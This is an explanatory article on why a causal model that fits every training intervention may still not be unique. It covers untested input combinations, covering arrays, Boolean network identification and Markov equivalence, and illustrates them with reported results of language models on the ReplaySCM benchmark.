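# Why a causal model can fit every training intervention and still not be the only one that does

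## Causal models, interventions and what it means to fit them

A causal model describes how the quantities in a system produce one another. Epidemiologists, economists and geneticists use such models to predict the effects of a change from outside, such as giving a patient a drug or switching off a gene in a cell. Correlations in past records are not enough to predict these effects. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. Gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it, so knocking out gene A reduces the trait but knocking out gene B does not change it.

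Experiments do better because an experiment is itself a change from outside, but nobody can run every experiment. Several models may reproduce all the results so far and still predict different results for the next experiment. A researcher who has found only one of these models cannot tell from its perfect fit alone whether others exist.

### A porch with three variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable with causes in the model has one mechanism, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes, called its parents. A variable with no causes in the model is a root variable, and its value comes from outside the model.

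Take a porch with an automatic lamp, and three variables that are each true (1) or false (0). Dark is 1 when it is dark outside, Lamp is 1 when the lamp is on, and Bright is 1 when there is enough light on the porch to read by. Dark is the root. The other two have mechanisms:

Lamp := Dark

Bright := (not Dark) or Lamp

A sensor turns the lamp on when it is dark, and the porch is bright during the day or whenever the lamp is on. The sign := means that the left side takes its value from the right side. Unlike an ordinary equation, it can't be read in reverse, because switching on the lamp does not make it night.

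To run the model, pick a value for the root and work forward, computing each variable once its parents have values. By day Dark is 0, so Lamp is 0 and Bright is 1. At night Dark is 1, so Lamp is 1 and Bright is again 1. Left alone, the porch is always bright. (Working forward like this requires that no variable be a cause of itself through some chain of other variables. Models that meet this condition are acyclic.)

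An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and switches off the variable's usual mechanism. Unscrewing the bulb, for example, is written do(Lamp=0), in notation that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the model, the line Lamp := 0 replaces Lamp := Dark, and the line for Bright stays the same. The altered model gives the same results as before for daytime, but at night Dark is 1, Lamp is 0 and Bright is 0.

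Seeing the lamp off is different from turning it off by unscrewing the bulb. On an untouched porch, the lamp is off only in daytime, so anyone who sees it off can conclude that the porch is bright. If someone has unscrewed the bulb, that conclusion no longer follows, because whether the lamp is on no longer depends on whether it is dark.

In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's general definition, each mechanism has one more input, a noise term. For example, in X3 := f3(X1, X2, U3), the term U3 stands for every unmeasured influence on X3. Neither of the porch's mechanisms has a noise term, so the root's value and the chosen intervention determine everything else. One wrong prediction is therefore enough to refute a model, and one observation of a combination of inputs is enough to establish what the mechanism does with that combination.

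### Fit, and what a few worlds can fix

A world is a table of cases that all arose under the same intervention, or under none. Here are two worlds from the porch example, with two cases each.

| World | Dark | Lamp | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| no intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(Lamp=0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| do(Lamp=0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A model fits a world if running it under that world's intervention reproduces every value it is meant to predict. It does not have to predict Dark, because Dark is a root and takes its value from the table. It also does not have to predict Lamp under do(Lamp=0), because the experimenter chose that value, so only the Bright column tests the model in that world. The solver, whoever must find the model, gets to see the training worlds. The examiner keeps back the held-out worlds to test the solver's answer.

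Suppose a solver sees the two worlds in the table and knows that the causal order is Dark, then Lamp, then Bright. Lamp can then depend only on Dark, and the world without intervention shows how. Bright can depend on both Dark and Lamp. Two true-or-false inputs have four combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 16 possible rules for Bright. The world without intervention shows the output for two of the combinations, which leaves 4 rules. The world do(Lamp=0) adds the case of a dark night with the lamp off, which leaves 2.

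One of these two rules is the true one. The other makes the porch bright exactly when Dark and Lamp have the same value, so turning on the lamp in daytime would make the porch dim. We know from experience with lamps that this is wrong, but the four rows do not contain that knowledge. Adding the world do(Lamp=1) would distinguish the rules, because its daytime row has Bright at 1 under the true rule and at 0 under the rival.

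A model is identifiable if a stated kind and amount of evidence fixes it uniquely within a stated class of models. The porch model is not identifiable from the known order and the two worlds in the table, but it becomes identifiable when do(Lamp=1) is added. It is also identifiable from the original two worlds if the solver may assume that a lamp never makes a porch darker, since this assumption removes the rival from the class. If the class is widened so that an unmeasured fourth variable might also affect the light on the porch, even three worlds may be too few.

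Statisticians usually call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always yield different probability distributions over the observable variables, so that unlimited data would determine the parameters. Some causal questions can't be answered even with unlimited observational data. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its Nobel prizes per head. Chocolate might cause prizes, prizes might cause chocolate consumption, or something like wealth might cause both. Without further assumptions, all three structures can generate the same distributions over the two quantities, so observation alone cannot distinguish them.

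A few particular worlds may not determine the model, even when unlimited data of every kind would. Someone who could try every setting of the lamp by day and by night would soon learn the rule for Bright. The two worlds in the table leave two candidates, and more rows of the same sort would not help, because a thousand more nights with the bulb unscrewed would only repeat a row already in the table. The solver needs another intervention to decide between the candidates.

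Statistical results about limited data address a related problem. Leibniz pointed out that if someone shakes ink from a pen onto paper at random, some equation will pass through all the spots. Fitting the points therefore proves little unless the equation had to come from a narrow class. Statistical learning theory makes this precise by measuring how rich a class of rules is, for instance by the largest number of points that rules in the class can label in every possible way (the VC dimension). If that number is small compared with the number of observations, with high probability a rule's error on new cases will not be much higher than its error on the observed ones.

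That guarantee, however, assumes that old and new cases come independently from the same distribution. A held-out world under a new intervention violates this assumption by design. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" for problems that violate it.

### The ReplaySCM task

The gap between fitting the data and finding the true model is easier to study when the examiner knows the true model. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) provides 1,300 problems of this kind as a benchmark for language models. The data in each problem come from a causal model called the generating model. The solver, which may be a language model or an ordinary search program, sees a handful of worlds and must write down a complete model.

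The generating models are like the porch model but larger. Each has 6 to 10 observed true-or-false variables, exactly three of which are roots. The mechanisms combine their parents with not, and, or, xor (true when two inputs differ) and iff (true when they agree; the absurd lamp rule is an iff). Every mechanism has at least two parents, and the program that generates the problems rejects a rule if one of its parents makes no difference or if its output never changes. The program assigns variable names like X1 and X7 at random, so the numbering is unrelated to the causal order. Everyday knowledge, such as how lamps work, doesn't help either.

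The solver gets 8 to 11 training worlds, usually with 10 to 12 rows each. Some have no intervention. In the others, the intervention usually sets one to three variables, which can include roots, either to one value for the whole world or to values that vary from row to row. Roots that are not set vary between rows and between worlds. Another 8 worlds are held out, and their interventions do not appear in the training worlds.

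To score a submission, an evaluator program first checks that it is a legal model, meaning that its formulas parse, use only permitted variables and contain no causal loop. The program then runs the submission on every world, row by row. It sets the intervened variables to their assigned values, copies the remaining roots from the table and computes everything else in causal order. Each mechanism takes as inputs the values that the submitted model has produced, so one early error can make several downstream values wrong. The submission fits a world only if every value it had to compute matches the table in every row.

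Formulas that express the same rule, such as "(not Dark) or Lamp" and "not (Dark and (not Lamp))", earn the same score. In one problem, xAI's language model Grok 4 submitted a model of size 100, counting operators and variables, where the generating model had size 39. The larger model fitted every training and held-out world and got full credit. Batzoglou leaves open whether the two models also agree in other worlds.

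The benchmark has four disclosure settings, which differ in how much of the causal structure the solver is given in advance. Ordered gives the solver the roots and the full causal order, so a mechanism may use only earlier variables. Block-order gives the roots and the order of groups of variables, but not the order within each group. Hidden-order gives only the roots. Hidden-roots gives neither the roots nor the order, and the solver must name the roots as part of its answer.

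Disclosure changes which models are admissible, and therefore what can be identified from the worlds. A rival in which X1 causes X2 is ruled out once the solver knows that X2 comes first. Disclosure also changes how hard it is to find any model that fits. A hundred of the generating models appear in all four settings with the same worlds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fitted every training world for 58 of these with the full order, 42 with the coarse order, 28 with the order hidden and 2 with the roots hidden too.

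### Perfect fits that fail

The full Ordered set, the easiest setting, has 250 problems. In spring 2026, Batzoglou ran GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, on them without tools or feedback on its answers. In 153 problems, its causal model fitted every training world, but only 86 of those 153 models (56%) also fitted every held-out world.

The averages imply that the other 67 failed on between two and three of the eight held-out worlds and got the rest entirely right. Because the data contain no noise and the generating model fits every world, even one failure proves that at least one mechanism in a submitted model behaves differently from the generating model's. A model that fits all the training worlds but differs from the generating model in this way is a surviving alternative.

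A conventional search program had the same trouble, so the problem isn't specific to language models working without tools. Batzoglou combined bnlearn, an established software package for learning causal graphs, with a routine that looks for true-or-false rules matching the data exactly. The combination fitted every training world in 249 of the 250 problems, but only 60% of those models also fitted every held-out world. Fitting every training world was therefore hardly a better sign of success on the held-out worlds than it had been for GPT-5.4. The combination still fitted all the training and held-out worlds in 149 problems, against 86 for GPT-5.4, because it fitted the training worlds in far more problems.

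A model can also fit all the held-out worlds without being the true model. Of GPT-5.4's 250 submissions, 153 fitted all the training worlds. Of those, 68 matched the generating model in every mechanism, and 85 had at least one mechanism wrong, including 18 that also fitted all the held-out worlds.

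## Untested input combinations: the right causes with the wrong rule

A solver can name exactly the right parents for a variable and still write the wrong rule for it. This can happen whenever some combination of the parents' values never appears in the training worlds. The rule must give an output for that combination, but no training row shows the correct one, so either choice fits.

### Counting the rules that remain

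If a variable has k parents, each true or false, the parents have 2^k possible combinations of values. A rule assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^(2^k) possible rules: 16 for two parents, 256 for three, and 65,536 for four. In data without noise, the first row containing a given combination determines its output and halves the number of rules that fit. If u combinations never appear, 2^u rules fit the data equally well.

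In the first two porch worlds, only a lamp burning in daytime was missing, so u was 1 and two rules remained.

Only rows in which the experimenter leaves the variable free count here, since a row from do(Bright=1) does not test the rule for Bright.

*On Learning Gene Regulatory Networks Under the Boolean Network Model* (Lähdesmäki, Shmulevich and Yli-Harja, 2003) gives the same count for networks of genes. In a Boolean network, each gene is on or off, and a rule computes its next value from the present values of some of the genes. The paper's procedure starts with a truth table whose outputs are all question marks and replaces them with 0s and 1s as observations come in. Each remaining question mark can become either value, so if k remain, 2^k rules fit the data. If the same input combination appears with both outputs, no rule on those inputs fits. In noise-free data, this proves that the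 assumed list of inputs is incomplete.

All 2^u rules are legal answers in ReplaySCM, because "not", "and" and "or" are enough to write any true-or-false rule. The number of fitting rules multiplies across mechanisms. If one mechanism has three untested combinations and another has two, 8 rules fit the first and 4 fit the second, which makes 32 models. The choices are independent because they affect only outputs for input combinations that never occur in training, so changing one mechanism does not alter any training value that reaches the other. A model with seven mechanisms and one untested combination in each has 128 versions that fit, and 127 of them are wrong.

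A solver who is sure of the parents can at least detect this kind of ambiguity by listing the input combinations missing from the table. Predictions that use only the combinations in the table are safe, since all the remaining rules agree on them.

### Where the gaps come from

Adding more rows does not necessarily test more combinations. A ReplaySCM model has three roots and no noise, so the 8 possible settings of the roots determine everything else. The worlds without an intervention can therefore contain at most 8 different rows in total, however many cases the examiner prints. For a mechanism with four parents, these rows leave at least 8 of the 16 input combinations untested, so at least 256 rules fit. Intervening on the roots doesn't help, because it only picks from the same 8 rows. Only interventions on variables that are not roots, such as unscrewing the bulb in the porch example,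 can produce new rows.

Even well-mixed data leave gaps when there are few rows. If each row contained one of the 16 combinations at random, seeing them all would take 54 rows on average. For some groups of problems, Batzoglou requires each non-root variable to be free in at least 33, 40 or 44 training rows. With 33 random rows, about two combinations would be missing on average, and with 44 rows about one. Many variables have more rows than the minimum, but the rows are less varied than random ones because the variables depend on one another.

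### A four-parent rule that GPT-5.4 got wrong

Batzoglou describes a Hidden-order problem in which GPT-5.4 made an error of exactly this kind. The variable X5 has four parents, and its true mechanism is

X5 := (X3 and X6) iff (X4 or X7)

GPT-5.4 submitted

X5 := (X3 and (X4 or (X6 iff X7))) or (X6 and not (X3 or X4 or X7))

The submission uses the right four parents. The whole model fitted every training world but only six of the eight held-out worlds. The table gives the output of both rules for all 16 combinations and shows the two halves of the true rule separately.

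| X3 | X4 | X6 | X7 | X3 and X6 | X4 or X7 | X5, true rule | X5, submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 (differs) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
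| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (differs) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (differs) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules disagree on three combinations. Written in the order X3, X4, X6, X7, they are 0000, 1100 and 1101.

When X3 is 0, the true rule turns X5 on exactly when X4 and X7 are both 0. The submission also requires X6 to be 1, so it wrongly gives 0 at 0000. When X3 is 1 and X4 is 0, the two rules agree. When X3 and X4 are both 1, the true rule makes X5 a copy of X6, but the submission always sets it to 1, which is wrong at 1100 and 1101.

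None of these three combinations can have occurred in a training row with X5 free. The submission reproduced every training value it had to compute, so in each such row its rule for X5 received the same inputs as the true rule and gave the same output. Batzoglou reports that 0000 never occurs in the training rows for X5, and the absence of the other two follows from the perfect fit. In those rows, X6 was therefore 1 whenever X3 and X4 were both 1, so GPT-5.4 had no example of X5's value when X3 and X4 are 1 and X6 is 0.

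With three outputs undetermined, at least 2^3 = 8 rules on these four parents fit the training worlds. The true rule and the submission are two of these eight. (More rules may fit, because the two could also agree on a combination that never occurred.) All eight give the same outputs on the other thirteen rows, and those rows show that the output depends on all four parents. For example, changing X3 alone turns 0010 into 1010 and changes the output from 1 to 0. Knowing the exact list of causes would therefore not have ruled out any of the eight.

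A held-out world that set X2, X3 and X6 row by row exposed the gap. In one of its rows, all four parents of X5 were 0. For that row, the true model gives X5=1 and the submission gives X5=0. Adding a training world with such a row would have ruled out the submission and three of the other rules.

Always taking the shortest rule that fits is not a reliable way to find the true one. Here it would have favored the true rule, which has 7 operators and variables, over the submission, which has 15. But in another of Batzoglou's problems, GPT-5.4 submitted a model that was shorter than the generating model (size 18 versus 28) and fitted every training world, yet failed on a held-out one.

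Batzoglou's published rates also show how often a model that fits has the right parents but a wrong rule. In the 250 Ordered problems, 81 of GPT-5.4's models fitted every training world and had the right parents for every variable. Of these, 13 had at least one wrong rule, and five of the 13 still fitted all the held-out worlds because no held-out row reached a combination where the rule was wrong. Untested combinations therefore account for 13 of the 85 wrong models that fitted every training world. The other 72 had the wrong parents for at least one variable. When the order was hidden, 67 models fitted every training world and had the right parents, and 19 of them had a wrong rule.

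### What coverage measures and what it can miss

Coverage is the share of relevant input combinations that appear at least once in the training worlds. If the relevant combinations are those of a variable's actual parents, full coverage means that u is 0 and only one rule on those parents fits. For X5, at most 13 of the 16 parent combinations appeared, or 81%.

ReplaySCM uses a more limited measure. For each non-root variable, Batzoglou takes sets of three variables (four in a few problems) that come before it in the causal order, and measures the share of their possible value combinations that appear in rows where the non-root variable is free. This share averaged about 89% across the 100 shared problems before Batzoglou added worlds.

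When every set of three earlier variables shows all 8 of its combinations, the data determine the rule for any mechanism with at most three parents, provided the solver knows which variables those parents are. But most problems allow up to four parents. The generator picks the number uniformly from two up to the maximum, so in these problems about a third of the mechanisms with at least four earlier variables available should have four parents.

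X5 shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose that the thirteen combinations on which the rules agree all occurred in the training rows. X5's four parents form four sets of three, each with 8 combinations, for a total of 32. The training rows would include 31 of them, or 97%, missing only X3=1, X4=1, X6=0, because 1100 and 1101 are both absent. The absence of 0000 would not lower the count, because each set of three is all zeros in some other row, such as 0001 or 1000. If someone then added a row with 1100, the three-variable count would reach 100%, but the outputs for 0000 and 1101 would still be undetermined and four rules would still fit the training data.

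The gap can be much larger than this. Consider a constructed case, which is not one found in the benchmark. Let A, B and C be roots, and let D be 1 when an odd number of them are 1. In every row without an intervention on D, an even number of the four variables are then 1. The possible rows are

0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

Any three of the four columns contain all 8 combinations, each exactly once. Suppose a fifth variable, E, has all four as parents. Eight of the 16 combinations of parent values never occur, so 2^8 = 256 rules fit. If the true rule made E equal to 1 only when an odd number of its parents are 1, E would be 0 in every row and would look like a constant.

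More observation would not rule out any of the 256 rules, and neither would interventions on A, B or C, since D would still follow them. Setting D directly produces the missing rows. Across all eight settings of the roots, do(D=0) produces four of them and do(D=1) produces the other four. But a procedure that added worlds only until three-way coverage was complete would stop before adding either intervention.

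### Covering arrays in software testing

Software testers have studied this problem for much larger systems. Commercial software often has more than 50 settings, according to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016). Even with only two options each, 50 settings give more than 10^15 configurations, too many to test. Testers instead try to build a test set that includes every combination of options for each small group of settings.

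A table of tests that achieves this is called a covering array. Each row is a test and each column is a setting. In an array of strength t, every combination of values for any t columns appears in at least one row. The eight rows in the constructed case form a covering array of strength 3 for four columns, and no smaller one exists, because three columns alone need eight rows.

*Partial Covering Arrays* (Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues, 2016) gives the well-known upper bound on size: for n settings with v options each, the number of rows in the smallest covering array of strength t grows no faster than (t−1) · v^t · log n. The bound rises slowly as settings are added. With t and v fixed, going from 50 settings to 2,500 about doubles it. It rises much faster with strength, because with two options per setting, each increase of t by one doubles the factor v^t.

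All the columns must be different, as *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* (2016) explains. If two columns were identical, no test would give those two settings different values. A table with N rows of 0s and 1s can have at most 2^N different columns, so n settings need at least log2 n tests.

Testers can accept a low strength because, in the research that *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* cites, most faults depended on only a few settings at once. Testing all pairs of settings would detect about 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Testing all groups of six was enough to find every fault in the systems examined.

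Someone trying to learn a rule has no comparable protection. In testers' terms, GPT-5.4's error at 1100 and 1101 is a three-way fault, which appears whenever X3=1, X4=1 and X6=0. A full set of three-way tests with X5 free would have exposed it. The error at 0000 is a four-way fault, so a rule that was wrong only there could pass every three-way test.

Sarkar and colleagues also study arrays that fall slightly short of full coverage. In one version, most groups of t columns must contain all their combinations of values, and in another, every group must contain most of them. Both versions significantly lower the upper bound on the number of tests needed, but a tester who uses them may miss a fault. In causal learning, each missing combination of values for a variable's actual parents doubles the number of rules that fit.

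### How much data determines a Boolean network

So far the solver has known which variables are the parents. If the solver must also find them, the data must rule out every other choice of parents as well as every wrong rule.

Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (2000), in *Algorithms for Identifying Boolean Networks and Related Biological Networks*, distinguish three problems that are often all called "learning". The consistency problem is to determine whether any network fits the examples and, if so, to find one. The counting problem is to determine how many networks fit, and the identification problem is to determine whether exactly one does. A solver that fits all the training worlds in ReplaySCM has solved only the consistency problem.

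For identification, Akutsu, Miyano and Kuhara (2000), in *Algorithms for Inferring Qualitative Models of Biological Networks*, state a theorem about how many examples are enough. An example consists of the values of all n genes at one moment and their values at the next. Suppose that no gene has more than K inputs and that the examples' starting values are uniformly random. Then a number of examples of order

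2^(2K) · (2K + α) · log n

identifies the network with probability at least 1 − 1/n^α, for any fixed α above 1. Here "identifies" means that the algorithm establishes that only one network fits.

The exponent is 2K rather than K because the parents are unknown. Two different rules for the same gene, each with at most K inputs, together involve at most 2K genes, and they must disagree on at least one combination of those genes' values. If the data include every combination of values for every 2K genes, they include that disagreement, and one of the rules will fail. So a covering array of strength 2K is enough. A particular combination of 2K values appears in a random row with probability 1/2^(2K), which explains the factor 2^(2K). The remaining factors make the data large enough to cover all the groups of 2K genes, which number fewer than n^(2K), at once.

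When each gene has few inputs, even a large network can be identified from relatively few examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes. *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (1999) proves that on the order of log n examples are both necessary and sufficient, and reports simulations in which about 100 examples identified a network of 100,000 genes with at most two inputs each. By the argument about identical columns, 16 examples would be too few for that network, since they allow only 65,536 different columns for 100,000 genes.

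The theorem is of little help for small networks with more inputs. With ten variables, at most four inputs each and α set to 2, the formula gives about 5,900 random rows, assuming natural logarithms and a constant factor of 1. Ten true-or-false variables have only 1,024 possible rows, and a ReplaySCM problem usually has at most about 130 training rows. The problem's model may still be identifiable, because the bound covers the worst case and a particular set of worlds may need fewer rows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any given problem in the benchmark.

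The theorem also depends on its assumptions:

- The limit K has to be small. Without any limit, the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Lähdesmäki and colleagues cite estimates of 2 or 3 inputs per gene on average in the bacterium *E. coli*, and between 4 and 8 in higher animals. A gene with 8 inputs has 256 combinations to cover even if a biologist already knows which inputs they are.
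- The starting values have to be random, as if someone tossed a coin for every gene. Nature seldom provides this. Akutsu and colleagues warn, for a related kind of model, that a system followed over time from one starting point may settle into an attractor, a state or cycle that it then keeps repeating, so that further measurements add nothing. Their remedy is to start the system from several different points.
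- The measurements have to be free of noise. With noise, a combination seen once is not settled, and the true rule may fail to match some rows. Akutsu and colleagues adapt their algorithm to discard a rule only when it mismatches more than a set share of the examples. In simulations with two inputs per gene and 4% noise, it needed less than three times as many examples as in the noiseless case.

Biologists can also force genes on or off. *Identification of genetic networks by strategic gene disruptions and gene overexpressions* (2003) studies this version of the problem and measures experimental effort by both the number of experiments and how many genes an experiment changes at once. Both matter for untested combinations. To test a particular combination, an experimenter who can set only one or two of a variable's four parents has to wait for the others to take the right values on their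 own.

A junta is a rule that depends on at most d of n variables, where the learner doesn't know which ones. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (2017) recounts Damaschke's proof of what a list of tests must contain to identify every such rule, when the experimenter can choose every input freely but must fix the whole list in advance. The list must show all 2^d combinations on every set of d variables, which makes it a covering array of strength d. This is necessary but not sufficient, and Damaschke's exact condition also requires the tests to connect different sets of variables in a certain way.

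A further condition is necessary because data that cover every combination of every three variables don't always determine a rule with at most three inputs. The eight rows of the constructed case have this coverage, but in all of them D is 1 exactly when an odd number of A, B and C are 1. A rule that makes E a copy of D therefore fits the same data as a rule that computes E from A, B and C and ignores D.

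## Different causal structures that give the same results

The two rules for E at the end of the last example give it different causes, and every row of data fits both equally well. Most of GPT-5.4's surviving alternatives in the Ordered problems also had the wrong parents for at least one variable. In a graph of a causal model, an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it helps to produce, so these alternatives have arrows missing or in the wrong places. Sometimes even unlimited rows of the same kind would not be enough to determine where the arrows belong.

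### A switch and two lamps

Let A be a wall switch, and let B and C be lamps. In one house, the switch feeds both lamps:

B := A

C := A

In a second house, the switch feeds only lamp B, and lamp C has a sensor that turns it on whenever lamp B is lit:

B := A

C := B

In both houses, lamps B and C are on when switch A is on and off when it is off. Only setting lamp B can tell the houses apart. Flipping the switch gives the same two results in both houses, and setting lamp C affects nothing else in either one.

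| Intervention | A | B | C in the first house | C in the second house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, or do(A) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none, or do(A) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(B=1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(B=1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(B=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do(B=0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Lighting lamp B by hand while the switch is off separates the two models, because lamp C stays dark in the first house and lights up in the second. Doing the same while the switch is on doesn't separate them, because lamp C is already lit in both houses.

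One informative row is not enough to identify the first house. Before anyone touches lamp B, four rules for C fit the data: C copies A, C copies B, C is on when both are on, and C is on when at least one is on. These rules have three different sets of parents, so without the unseen input combinations, the data do not determine C's causes or its rule. In the first house, the row with A=0 and B=1 eliminates the second and fourth rules, but the third still fits the data until someone turns lamp B off while the switch is on.

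### A rival that changes one arrow

The same ambiguity occurs in ReplaySCM. In a task called Alternative-SCM, the solver receives a complete model that fits the training worlds and must return a different model that also fits them. It must also give an intervention on one variable, and values for the roots, for which the two models disagree. Batzoglou describes a problem in which the supplied model has the roots X3, X4 and X8 and these mechanisms:

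X1 := X3 xor X8

X2 := X3 xor X8

X6 := X1 xor X2

X7 := X1 xor X2

X5 := X4 iff ((X1 and X6) xor (X2 or X4))

GPT-5.4 changed one line, replacing the rule for X6 with

X6 := X7

In the supplied model, X6 and X7 have the same two causes, and neither affects the other. In GPT-5.4's alternative, X7 causes X6, and X1 and X2 affect X6 only through X7. Both models fit every training world.

X1 and X2 have the same rule, so they are equal unless someone sets one of them. The xor of two equal values is 0, so X6 and X7 are both 0 unless someone sets X1, X2, X6 or X7. Making X1 and X2 unequal turns on both X6 and X7 in both models. The models disagree only when someone sets X7 to a value other than X1 xor X2 and leaves X6 free. Since the rival fits every training world, no training row met that condition.

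GPT-5.4 proposed do(X7=1) as the separating experiment, with X3=1, X4=1 and X8=0:

| Model | X1 | X2 | X7 (set) | X6 | X5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supplied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This intervention separates the models in all eight settings of the roots, because X6 always differs. X5 also differs in the four settings where X1 is 1. The models therefore differ in 12 of the 32 values they compute, or 37.5%, which is the rate Batzoglou reports. On its own, do(X7=0) would not separate them, because X7 is already 0. It would help only if combined with another intervention that made X1 and X2 unequal.

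GPT-5.4 also attempted the linked Hidden-order problem, where it had to find a model from the worlds alone, and fitted only 4 of the 9 training worlds. That attempt already contained the line X6 := X7. It also contained X7 := X1 xor X3 xor X8, which replaces X2 with its two causes. This substitution changes the results only when an intervention sets X2, so, as in the puzzle of the two houses, the question is whether X7 depends on X2 or directly on X2's causes. The attempt's rule for X5 is wrong even with no intervention and correct inputs, because it gives 1 instead of 0 when X3=0, X4=0 and X8=1.

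Most of GPT-5.4's successful answers in the Alternative-SCM task changed arrows. When the problem included the order, 83% changed the parents of exactly one variable, and 16% changed one variable's rule but kept its parents. With the order hidden, the figures were 66% and 33%. These percentages describe the edits GPT-5.4 made, so they do not show how common each kind of rival is among all existing rivals.

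Across all nine language models, successful answers changed 139 mechanisms in the first layer below the roots, and every change altered the parents. The likely reason is that the roots vary freely, so the training rows usually contain every combination of their values. When they do, a rule whose parents are all roots has no undetermined outputs, so a rival rule has to include a different parent.

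### What knowing the order removes

A solver who knows the causal order can discard every candidate in which a later variable causes an earlier one. The order alone doesn't rule out candidates that wrongly include an earlier variable as a cause of a later one.

Suppose a solver in the first house has seen only the untouched lamps and the effects of flipping the switch, and knows that A is a root. If the order of the lamps is unknown, seven models fit. In one, both lamps copy the switch. In three, C depends on B, through the rules "B", "A and B" or "A or B". In the other three, B and C swap roles. Learning that the order is A, B, C rules out these last three and leaves four models.

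If the solver knows the order, one world that sets lamp B opposite to the switch, both when the switch is on and when it is off, is enough to show that lamp C copies lamp A. Otherwise, the solver also needs a world that sets C, to show that B does not follow C.

Batzoglou gives an example of a backward arrow from two versions of one problem, with the same generating model and worlds. The causal order is X8, X7, X3, X5, X2, X1, X6, X4, and the true rule for X2 is

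X2 := X5 xor ((X7 iff X8) and (X3 xor X7))

Told the order, GPT-5.4 wrote an equivalent rule for X2, and its model fitted all the training and held-out worlds. With the order hidden, it submitted

X2 := (X1 xor X5 xor X7 xor X8) or (X5 and X8 and not X1)

The submission's rule for X2 uses X1 where the true rule uses X3. X1 comes after X2 in the order, so the Ordered version would not have allowed it as a parent. Batzoglou explains that X1 agrees with X3 often enough to look like a reasonable substitute. The two can stop agreeing once an experimenter sets X1. In one held-out world, the experimenter sets X1, X5 and X7 row by row. In a row where X1, X3, X7 and X8 are 1 and X5 is 0, the true rule gives X2=0 and the submission gives X2=1.

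The submission also failed on the training worlds, matching only 5 of the 9, so it is not an alternative model that fits the training data. Disclosing the order prevented a mistake that GPT-5.4 could have caught by checking its answer against those worlds. In the house with the lamps, by contrast, the backward models fit everything the solver has seen, so the order adds information that is not in the data.

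Among GPT-5.4's models that fit every training world but had at least one wrong mechanism, wrong parents were about equally common with and without the order. In the 250 Hidden-order problems, 109 fitting models had at least one wrong mechanism, and 90 of those (83%) had the wrong parents for at least one variable. In the Ordered problems, the share was 85%. An Ordered submission cannot contain a backward arrow, so all of the wrong parents there were earlier variables.

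### Equivalence classes

Statisticians have a general theory of which graphs data can distinguish. It usually assumes unlimited data and mechanisms with noise. A graph then restricts the possible probability distributions, because the joint probability of all the variables must be a product with one factor for each variable, and each factor may depend only on that variable and its parents:

f(x1, …, xp) = f(x1 | parents of x1) · … · f(xp | parents of xp)

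Two graphs are Markov equivalent if exactly the same distributions satisfy this condition for both. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, start from this definition and Verma and Pearl's 1990 theorem that two acyclic graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads erased. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables with no line between them.

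Take three graphs with the same two lines:

A → B → C

A ← B → C

A ← B ← C

The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C have the same skeleton and no v-structures, so they are Markov equivalent. In all three, A and C are related, but A tells us nothing more about C once we know B. The graph A → B ← C has the same skeleton but also a v-structure, so A and C are unrelated until we learn B. The 25 acyclic graphs on three variables fall into 11 Markov equivalence classes. The largest class contains the six graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables. If the true graph is one of those, observation alone can't show the direction of any of its arrows.

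Interventions can distinguish some Markov equivalent graphs, because setting a variable from outside removes all the arrows into it. Hauser and Bühlmann call two graphs interventionally equivalent, for a given list of experiments, if both can produce the same combinations of distributions across the whole list. To pass the test in their main theorem, the two graphs must be Markov equivalent, and for every experiment they must still have the same skeleton after we delete the arrows into the variables that the experiment sets.

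An experiment on A deletes the line between A and B in the second and third graphs above, but not in the first. Combining this experiment with observation therefore identifies the first graph if it is the true one, but cannot distinguish the second from the third. An experiment on B distinguishes all three, because it leaves only the line to C in the first graph, both lines in the second, and only the line to A in the third.

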